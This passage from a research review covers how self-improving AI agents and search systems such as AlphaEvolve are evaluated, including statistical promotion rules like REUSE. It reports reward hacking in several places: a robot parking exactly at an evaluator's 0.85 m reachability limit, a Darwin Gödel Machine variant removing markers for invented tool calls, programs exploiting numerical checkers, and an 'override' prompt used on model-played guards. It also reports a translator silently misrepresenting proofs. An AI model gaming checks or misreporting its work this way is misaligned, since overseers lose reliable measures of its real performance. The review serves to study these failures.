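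The first three benchmarks contain new tasks of kinds that the search had already used. Improving a physics-based weather forecast was a new kind of task. The final agent found the same type of improvement in all three attempts, while the first agent found a comparable one at most once. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single task. If the first agent did succeed once, distributing the four successes at random among the six attempts would give the final agent three of them one time in five.

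Some of the accepted changes look useful for almost any search. The final agent pursues several approaches instead of always refining the best solution, and it sends the model a short summary instead of the full history, which can leave more of the budget for new attempts. But the researchers could not establish which parts produced the gains. At least one part, a rule meant to avoid solutions with lucky scores, never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs.

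The final agent also included a patch that stopped one task's private scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it could have raised the private grade without making the agent better at research. It also shows that the agent's code could affect the private scoring.

The researchers also ran a swap test. An agent from the middle of the run and the engineers' agent each spent 50 rounds improving the same starting agent, and each did this three times. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent showed no advantage, though three runs each are too few to reliably detect a modest one.

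### Gains that carry over only in part

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of evolving agents, using two harnesses (MiniSWE and Codex) and two development benchmarks (97 banking tasks and 89 command-line tasks). Each of the 16 resulting agents attempted every task eight times. The average success rate rose for 11 agents and fell for 5. All 16 solved some tasks that the unmodified agent had failed on all eight attempts, but they also failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the unmodified agent had solved.

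They then ran each agent on an unfamiliar benchmark of the same general kind. The banking agents handled customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms companies, and the command-line agents worked on long programming projects. AHE had raised average success on the banking tasks by 5.4 points with MiniSWE and 5.9 with Codex. On the unfamiliar tasks, the MiniSWE agent gained 2.7 points and the Codex agent lost 1.7.

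Of the 16 agents, 11 had improved on their development benchmark. Success on the unfamiliar benchmark rose for 5 of those 11 and for 2 of the other 5. Many of these changes were small enough to be noise, but in this sample, improvement on the development benchmark barely predicted whether an agent would improve on the unfamiliar one.

The result also depends on the measure. The share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts fell for seven of the eight banking agents and rose for seven of the eight command-line agents. The falls were at most one point from a starting level above 96%, so they could be due to chance. Some of the rises were larger. AHE with Codex rose from 77.0% to 85.0% on the programming projects, but its average success rate stayed at 45%, so it solved more of the projects at least once without becoming more reliable overall.

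Eight of the 11 agents with higher average success on their development benchmark also cost more per attempt. For example, HyperAgents with Codex raised success on the command-line tasks from 69.9% to 72.6% and the cost per attempt by 25%. An agent that costs more per attempt can still save money if it needs fewer attempts. AHE with MiniSWE solved 56.7% of the banking tasks at least once in four attempts, and cost less in total than the unmodified agent, which solved 54.6% in eight.

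### Finding out why a change helps

A change can help on several benchmarks for a reason other than the one its author recorded. RRSI's check for missing figures may work because it finds missing figures, or because any interruption makes the agent reread its file. Replacing the check's findings with a general reminder to reread the file would help distinguish between these explanations.

Wang, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison. They took two changes from each of eight evolved agents, added each change alone to the unmodified agent, and compared its effect with that of a general reminder to, for example, check tools and verify results. Fifteen of the 16 changes did better than the reminder. This suggests that their specific content usually mattered, unlike that of the ReasoningBank lessons that rows of symbols could replace. But the reminder made the agent worse in two of the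 four settings, so beating it was sometimes easy. Only 11 of the 16 changes beat the unmodified agent.

Some changes may work only in combination. In one agent developed on the command-line tasks, two changes tested separately gave success rates of 69.1% and 68.0%, both below the unmodified agent's 69.9%. With both changes, the agent reached 72.6%. RRSI allows only one edit per candidate, which makes it easier to tell which edits help but could lead it to reject both changes in such a pair.

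Sorting failures by type can also show where a gain came from. Tian and colleagues used harness evolution on a small Qwen model that planned trips, and its score on 72 held-out tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.30. On the development tasks, the share of attempts that failed through repeated tool calls or running out of steps fell from 64% to 37%. On the held-out tasks, the model delivered a plan in 90% of attempts, up from 55%. But where it delivered a plan both with and without the evolved harness, the average score differed by about 0.02, so the agent had learned to finish more plans but planned about as well as before.

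## Statistical rules for deciding which changes to keep, and how often studies test their claims

When a search accepts one change after another, its reported score can rise steadily even if none of the changes has any effect. Chen and colleagues calculate the average size of this false gain. They also proved why an ordinary run can't show that an improver got better.

### A loop that improves nothing

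Suppose a loop scores its starting system and then 99 proposals, accepting each one that scores higher than the current system. Suppose also that every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, so the scores differ only because of noise.

The current system always has the highest score so far, so a proposal has to set a new record to be accepted. The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the starting system. The next needs the highest of three scores, which has a 1/3 chance, and so on up to the 99th, which needs the highest of 100. The expected number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

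1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final system has the highest of the 100 scores. If the noise follows a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, while the starting system's score is on average correct. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the loop would typically report a rise from 50% to about 62%. A test whose tasks and grader were not used in the search would show an average gain of zero.

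This calculation assumes that score errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. In real loops, every version usually attempts the same development tasks, so some of the luck is shared and cancels out in comparisons. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Requiring a minimum gain also reduces the number of accepted changes. The figures are therefore a reference point, not an estimate for any particular system. The effect does occur in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, in which 19 of 23 top candidates scored higher in their first evaluation than they averaged in later ones.

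If the loop wrote a note after each acceptance, it would store about four explanations of gains that never happened. Each note would fit the records, because the score did rise after the change and a language model can usually attribute the rise to something in the code change. If the loop also recorded its failures, it would store about 95 false reports of harm, one for each proposal that scored below the current system.

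Retesting each accepted change against the previous version on new tasks would help, but a worthless change would still score higher about half the time, so the loop also needs a threshold that allows for noise. Developers can measure how much apparent gain selection alone produces by running the same loop with shuffled feedback.

### Using a held-out set more than once

New tasks are expensive, so developers often reuse the same held-out set. Each result then influences the next proposal, and the held-out set gradually becomes a development set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to limit this.

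The Thresholdout algorithm lets a researcher study the training data freely but controls what they learn about the held-out data. For each question, it compares a model's average score on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, such as 0.01, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with some noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering questions. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of the questions reveal overfitting.

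Their other algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only "yes" or "no". Suppose a "yes" would be wrong with probability β if the researcher had fixed the question in advance. If the question instead depends on earlier answers, which could have come out in H different ways, the probability of a wrong "yes" is at most H × β. Limiting the number of "yes" answers keeps H small. Twenty answers can come out in about a million ways, but only 1,351 if at most three are "yes".

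### The REUSE rule

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of counting to self-improvement in a method called REUSE. Before the search begins, the developer draws n evaluation tasks at random from the kind of task that matters, and every round uses the same set. In each round the system proposes K candidates and can use any development data to do so. REUSE then reports back only which candidate, if any, it promoted, without the evaluation scores or the tasks that each candidate failed.

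On tasks scored pass or fail, REUSE ignores those where the candidate and the current version get the same result. If M tasks remain and the candidate wins W of them, its p-value is the chance of getting at least W heads in M tosses of a fair coin. REUSE promotes a candidate only if this p-value is at most δ/2. In round t, after p promotions,

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

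Here α is the error allowance for the whole run, set at 0.05 in the experiments. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had promotions. Multiplying that number by K^p gives the number of possible histories, because any of the K candidates could have been promoted each time. The remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the current round, and the other terms divide the allowance among rounds and numbers of promotions. REUSE uses the other half of δ to calculate a lower bound on the total improvement so far. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

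REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run raises the expected score on tasks of the same kind. This holds because the evaluation set can influence the search only through the promotion decisions. Each possible history of decisions determines the next candidates without further information from the evaluation tasks, so REUSE can treat all possible comparisons as if they had been listed in advance.

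This protection makes small improvements hard to detect. With eight candidates per round, three promotions in 99 rounds could have happened in about 80 million ways. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. If d is 10% and there are 2,000 evaluation tasks, this is 2.7 points in the first round and 6.0 points in round 100 after three promotions. With 10,000 tasks, the figures fall to 1.2 and 2.7 points.

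Many of the agent searches in earlier sections used between 50 and 200 development tasks. If two versions differed on 20 tasks out of 100, a candidate in the first round would have to win 18 of them, a gain of 16 points. REUSE could therefore certify a large jump on such a benchmark, but not the gains of a few points that harness searches often report, even if some of those gains are real.

### How REUSE performed

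Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a single problem, predicting whether a patch of land has a particular type of forest cover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a machine learning program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each promotion rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. They used 50,000 separate examples to estimate whether each promotion was a real improvement:

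| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain in points | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate each round | 19% | 7.04 | 17% | 7.19 |
| Search among the top four versions | 21% | 6.72 | 14% | 6.85 |
| Search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 18% | 3.89 | 8% | 4.03 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 2% | 6.45 | 1% | 7.23 |
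| 5% allowance split equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 0% | 2.35 | 0% | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0% | 7.02 | 0% | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions, compared with up to 20.7% for the other rules, and its final gain was within 0.04 points of the best other rule's. Every change it promoted improved accuracy by at least 0.34 points, so noise in the held-out estimates is unlikely to explain the absence of false promotions.

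The false promotions did little harm to the final program. Promoting the best candidate each round worked as well as REUSE, presumably because the mistakes were small and real gains outweighed them. But a system that wrote a note explaining each promotion would have stored a false explanation almost one time in five.

The equal split, a standard correction for multiple tests, also made no false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to avoid them. Much of REUSE's high final gain may also come from a drafting stage that its rivals lacked, in which it could build up changes using 20,000 development examples and submit the draft only when it looked promising. In a follow-up experiment, it consulted the 2,000 evaluation examples only 4.3 times per run on average. A variant that skipped the drafts and tested one candidate every round also made no false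 promotions, but it made only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the test itself matters. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening so that more bad candidates got through. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current version and made 47 correct promotions. Without the test, the same process made six false promotions in ten runs.

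### Gaming that the guarantee allows

A REUSE promotion means the grader will probably give the new version higher scores on similar tasks. If a trick earns undeserved points on every task, it raises the expected score, so REUSE is likely to promote it. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's variant 114, which removed the markers used to detect invented tool calls, would have kept its high score on new tasks. A larger evaluation set would only have made its promotion more certain.

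The guarantee also doesn't extend to other kinds of tasks. The instructions that Meta-Harness tailored to a legal grading scheme raised scores on held-out legal tasks, so REUSE could have promoted them correctly by its own standard. A promotion also doesn't show that the system's explanation of the gain is right. The guarantee requires evaluation tasks independent of the starting system, which is hard to ensure with a public benchmark that the language model may have seen in training.

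Some evidence suggests that such strict control is often unnecessary. Both Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use of test sets has caused less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts, including in studies of the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and Kaggle's machine learning competitions. The worst case assumes a proposer that uses each result to exploit quirks of the test set, whereas most developers try reasonable ideas. The forest experiment also found little overfitting. When the loop promoted the best candidate each round, scores on the 2,000 evaluation examples overstated its final gain of about 7 points by only 0.43 points.

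This is less reassuring for agents, because noise is about 4.5 times as large on 100 tasks as on 2,000. There can also be many false promotions even when the overall error is small, as there were in that experiment.

### A census of 114 studies

To find out how often researchers check their claims, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, an online repository of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. By 17 October 2026 they had found 173 papers, 106 of which had appeared since 1 September. They kept the 114 that ran a self-improvement loop and evaluated the result. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

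A language model read each paper and proposed answers to a fixed list of questions about its evaluation. A person who had not seen those answers then coded a random sample of 30 papers. The two disagreed on 177 items, and a third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, agreed with the person on 174 of them. The model recorded that 66% of the 29 sampled papers that remained in the census had tested on tasks not used for any selection, but the corrected figure was 41%. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and recoded the other papers, again with the model's help.

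The results for the 90 self-described recursive systems were as follows:

| What the study reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method at the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more full runs, each evaluated beyond the development signal | 20 of 90 (22%) |
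| A control with shuffled feedback or similar | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| A promotion rule that allows for noise | 17 of 90 (19%) |

The human-coded sample included 22 of these studies, of which only 45% tested on tasks not used for selection and 14% audited repeated runs. With so few studies, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%. That range includes the census figure of 60%, but the model's errors in the sample suggest that 60% is too high.

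Twenty-seven studies evaluated beyond the development tasks but without full separation. Fourteen of them also used the evaluation tasks for selection, such as picking the best version. Their reported scores have the same problem as the worthless loop's, because each is the highest of several noisy scores. Another five studies held out only part of the main result, and the other eight did not explain how they had separated the tasks.

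Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, and 23 of them reported a related comparison, which favoured the proposed method in 22 cases. Only four ran a swap test with the same starting system and budget. The later improver did better in three of these tests. In the fourth, which tested a system called STOP, the improved improver did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

The census records what papers report, so a missing check does not mean a claim is false. The gaps probably exist partly because repeating a full run can be expensive. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase, so Chen and colleagues coded 20 established works on self-improvement, 18 of them from outside the search. They found a similar pattern, with 95% evaluating beyond the development tasks but only 25% auditing repeated runs.

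### A robot that never reached the top shelf

Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a simulated kitchen robot kept acquiring new skills but never completed its main task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and later GPT-6 Astra, spent 123 rounds improving the robot's software. The agents wrote the robot's skills and installed other models, while people could repair only the evaluation, the memory and the description of the robot's controls. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. The system accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed all 486 completed attempts at this task.

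Chen and colleagues write that each accepted change had passed replays of old failures and comparisons on new scenes. But the figures in Wang's report show that between rounds 40 and 65, the system accepted 22 changes that tied with the old skill in every comparison on new scenes. The system required no improvement where the old skill already succeeded, so replays of failures the agent had already seen decided the outcome. REUSE would have rejected all 22, because its p-value is 1 when two versions never differ. Other comparisons were noisy. When the system reran 36 pairs of trials in which the old and new skills had differed, 16 of the differences did not recur.

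Some accepted behaviour gamed the metric. The evaluator counted a target as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm. The robot learned to park just inside that limit and then could not grasp the object. 276 of its recorded successes were at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. More test scenes would not have exposed this, because the same trick satisfied the evaluator in every scene.

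The agent also relied on shortcuts to find the top shelf. The robot's image models could find shelves but not tell which was on top, so the agent wrote geometric rules to identify it. The skill eventually had 3,056 lines of code and 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts to fix failures recorded in two scenes, the rules worked every time in one scene and never in the other. An earlier fix had passed every test in round 36, then stopped working when the robot's programs and viewpoints changed.

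At least one accepted change was a real improvement that could not yet help with the task. In round 118, a new grasping skill beat the old one in unseen scenes, including one from a held-out task, and the wins recurred when the system repeated the trials. The robot then failed its next 60 attempts at the fridge task and two simpler ones. Improving one step of a long task raises the overall success rate by

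chance of reaching the step × improvement at that step × chance of completing the rest

If the robot reaches a step in 3% of attempts and completes the remaining steps 10% of the time, improving that step by 20 percentage points raises overall success by only 0.06 points. A hundred attempts would test the new skill only about three times. In the later rounds, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step, which depends on perception, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerned perception.

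The system's memory also stored false failures. An agent could submit a request for research into a missing capability, but for much of the run the system treated some of these requests as code and recorded them as failed attempts because they did not move the robot. In 15 cases, the agent declined to work on a problem because it treated a lost request as already on file. The repaired memory labels each idea as tested and rejected, untestable, stopped by a technical fault, pending or never run. Only "tested and rejected" counts as evidence against an idea.

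Wang reports that when the agent was asked to repair a skill but declined and explained why, it had often found a real fault in the evaluation or test code. The agent could not fix that code, and people made 113 repairs during the run, about two for every accepted change. Wang suggests letting agents propose such repairs, then replaying past decisions to see which ones each repair would reverse, but has not tested this.

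## Mathematical search: exploited checkers, general formulas and proofs

Statistical rules such as REUSE can limit the chance of keeping a worthless change, but only on tasks like the ones tested. In mathematics, a proof can cover every case, including untested ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, on 67 problems. The search exploited several of the problems' checkers, but it also found general formulas, and other AI systems then proved one of its results.

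### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores the new versions. In the standard "search mode", each program searches for a better object, such as an arrangement of points. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it receives the score of the best one it finds.

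According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. A mathematician can check such a solution without trusting the program that found it. But the search responds only to the evaluator's score, and many evaluators use approximations.

### Evaluators that accepted impossible answers

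A graph is a set of points, some of them joined in pairs. One problem is to find the fewest triangles a large graph can contain, given the share of pairs that are joined. If half of the pairs are joined, the graph may have no triangles, but if two-thirds are joined, at least 22.2% of all triples of points must form triangles. Alexander Razborov had already proved the minimum for every share, and the researchers wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it without being told what the problem was.

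Each program supplied 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted their triangle shares against their shares of joined pairs and connected the points with straight lines. AlphaEvolve had to make the area under these lines as small as possible. The true curve bulges upwards between some of its points, so a straight line between them passes below it. When 60% of pairs are joined, the line between the two graphs described above passes through 13.3%, while Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area was smaller than the true minimum.

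The researchers replaced the straight lines with limits they could prove. Removing connections can't add triangles, and raising the share of joined pairs by some amount raises the minimum triangle share by at most three times that amount. Given only the same two graphs, the new evaluator would assume 22.2% at the 60% mark, safely above the true minimum. Gaps between graphs now worsened the score instead of improving it, and the search converged on the correct curve.

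The researchers caught this error because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, they might have mistaken an impossible score for a new record.

In another problem, Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon where every vertex has four others at the same distance. Tao, who co-wrote the paper, recounts in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points so close together that the computer couldn't tell their distances apart. The final evaluator scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided its error by the square of its shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplied the error by a million. AlphaEvolve then found polygons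 where every vertex had three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

Integrals caused similar trouble. A computer can estimate the area under a curve by sampling its height at, for example, 1,000 points. A curve with height 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else would appear to have an area of 1, although its true area is 0. On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the evaluator's integration method and earned impossibly high scores. The researchers would now allow only step functions, which stay level over intervals of a fixed width, so a computer can integrate them exactly.

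Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value, so the evaluator can use the worst value in that range. The team applied the same principle to the "moving sofa" problem of finding the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. Their evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, not just at sampled moments. In a three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

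Evaluators that depend on language models are harder to secure. In one logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that questioned three guards, some of whom might lie, to find the door hiding $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always reveal the right door if the guards followed the rules, but these earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood them. Later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, so selecting programs by score alone would have discarded a correct solution.

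### One program for every size

Even an exact evaluator checks only the object it receives, and a record arrangement of 11 points may not help in arranging 12. To look for patterns, the researchers used a "generalizer mode", in which one program must produce a solution for any problem size n. The evaluator averages the program's scores over many sizes.

Testing a program at new sizes can separate a real pattern from a lucky construction. A program that has only stored a good arrangement of 11 points can't produce one for 1,000, but a program that uses a real pattern should still work.

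In one test, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve the scoring function for a classic problem without naming it. The problem is how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. After one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve produced a program based on the correct general answer, measured in block widths:

½ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With four blocks the sum is 1.04, so the top block can lie entirely beyond the edge. The program also subtracted twice the evaluator's rounding tolerance, because the evaluator rejected stacks exactly at the tipping point. The sum would be right under any sound evaluator, but the size of the deduction is specific to this evaluator. The problem is famous, so the language model may have recalled the formula rather than derived it.

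A program can succeed at many sizes and still miss the general pattern. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid, leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. The researchers scored programs only on perfect squares, such as 36 and 49. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all of these, which takes n + 2√n − 3 tiles, or 45 for n = 36. But when the researchers ran one such program on other sizes, its results were inconsistent, a flaw that testing more perfect squares would not have exposed.

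Sometimes no practical test is large enough. Another problem asks for a set of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, that has few different sums and few different products. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better than N^(3/2), the best known result for large primes. The researchers analysed the construction and concluded that its advantage came from the small size of N and would disappear for very large primes. The relevant quantity, log log N, is about 2.3 for the N of roughly 31,600 in these tests, and N would have to exceed 10^46 to double it.

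### From a search result to a checked proof

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that an AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who can certify the result. Georgiev and colleagues used both in their work on Kakeya sets.

In arithmetic modulo a prime p, numbers wrap around after p − 1, much like the hours on a clock. Three coordinates of this kind give a space of p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make the set as small as possible. Using generalizer mode on many large primes, AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and its number of points is

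p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same two leading terms, so the improvement is slight.

The researchers gave Deep Think, another Google AI system, constructions that did well on many primes, and it derived formulas for the constructions' sizes and wrote proofs. They then compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. Two different cubic formulas can agree at no more than three primes, so a match at four would identify the right formula if the size were known to follow a cubic. Only a proof could establish that the size follows a cubic for every prime in question.

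For one construction, a third system, AlphaProof, also translated Deep Think's proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. This was possible because the proof, though long, used fairly elementary counting, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything required.

People chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and the prompts, passed the results from one system to the next and compared the formulas with the counts. The paper does not say who wrote the formal statement that AlphaProof proved. In four dimensions, people also had to check Deep Think's proof by hand, because it was too difficult for AlphaProof and gave no exact formula to compare with the counts. The proof showed that the four-dimensional construction worked but not whether it was new, and they later learned that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already published essentially the same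 one.

### What the proof settles

The Lean proof covers every prime included in its statement, so the construction can't fail at one that wasn't tested, and rounding errors can't affect it. But it certifies only the statement as written. If the formal definition of a Kakeya set had accidentally left out some directions, the proof could still be valid, but it would establish a different result.

A valid proof may also fail to show people why the result holds. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *AlphaEvolve* thread (2025), Eric Wieser wrote that, as he understood it, the Lean proof was meant to ensure that the argument was correct, not to explain it to people. Kim Morrison had noticed many steps in the proof that looked redundant.

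For another problem, an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, the researchers worked out the explanation themselves. They had believed that a certain constant in the inequality had to be at least 0.6 for degree 5, but AlphaEvolve's results pointed to 0.543. They saw their mistake when they examined its polynomials. In the key case, reaching 0.6 would take five real roots of equal absolute value, and five such numbers can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. An even number of them can, which explains why the search confirmed the researchers' original belief for even degrees. They proposed a corrected inequality for odd degrees, which a mathematician named Tang later proved.

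### Proofs of the wrong statement

Many AI systems now translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, but Lean can't check whether a translation preserves the original meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a "proof" that succeeds only because the translation uses sInf, Lean's function for the greatest lower bound of a set. sInf returns a value even when no such bound exists, so the proof never has to establish that one does.

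A small change in wording can make a formal statement false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, attains its maximum. A correct translation says that if the set is not empty, it contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. Without the condition that the set is not empty, the statement is false. Reversing the order of x and y gives the statement that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of the statements that a leading AI translator produced from graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals.

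A translator can also game Lean's check by producing a translation that Lean accepts but that misrepresents the original proof. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time and revises any translation that Lean rejects as badly formed. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for instance, the dimensions would not match, and Lean would reject a faithful translation. In 12 cases, the system silently corrected an error of this kind, despite instructions to preserve students' mistakes. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps and 18 of 1,038 correct ones, a rate about eleven times higher for the incorrect steps.

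*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that automated searches for counterexamples can detect errors in formal statements. Such a search could reveal the missing condition in the theorem about maxima by trying the empty set. It would not catch the reversed version, which has no counterexamples. A person could expose that error by trying a case where the original theorem should fail. For example, the function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, yet the reversed statement still holds there.

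### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took the demand for proof as far as it can go. His theoretical machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that defines success. It searches for a new program together with a proof that

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the current one

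When it finds such a pair, it runs the new program, which can rewrite any of the software, including the proof search. The proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting, because continuing with the current program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls these changes globally optimal, given the utility function and provided that the axioms are consistent.

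The machine would never keep a change because of a lucky score, but it would inherit any flaw in its utility function, and more careful proofs would not fix that flaw. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward, and the machine can easily prove that it should stop its preparations and start pressing. If the designers had meant the reward to measure useful work, the machine would have proved that gaming the reward was the best plan. Likewise, if the utility were the score that variant 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed, removing the markers could be a provable improvement.

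False axioms about the environment could also lead to a valid proof that a harmful change is useful. And the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or the proof would take too long.

### Why most lessons can't be proved

The Gödel machine can turn the current contents of its memory into a theorem. Suppose it were the coding system whose version 13 scored 55% and version 14 scored 62%. It could add a theorem stating that its log contains those two scores. To add a theorem stating that reading the whole error message caused version 14's improvement, it would need axioms strong enough to prove what version 14 would have scored without doing so.

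In mathematics, the definitions of a prime and a line contain everything a proof needs. Agents' lessons are mostly about customers, websites and language models, which nobody has described so completely. A developer could assume probabilities for how customers react to refunds and prove which policy is best under them. But the conclusion would be only as reliable as those probabilities, which would have to come from observation.

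Some parts of a lesson can still be proved. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to try again whenever its proposed fix was empty, and a programmer could prove that the new code always does so. Whether trying again repairs more bugs depends on the language model and the bugs, so finding out requires an experiment.
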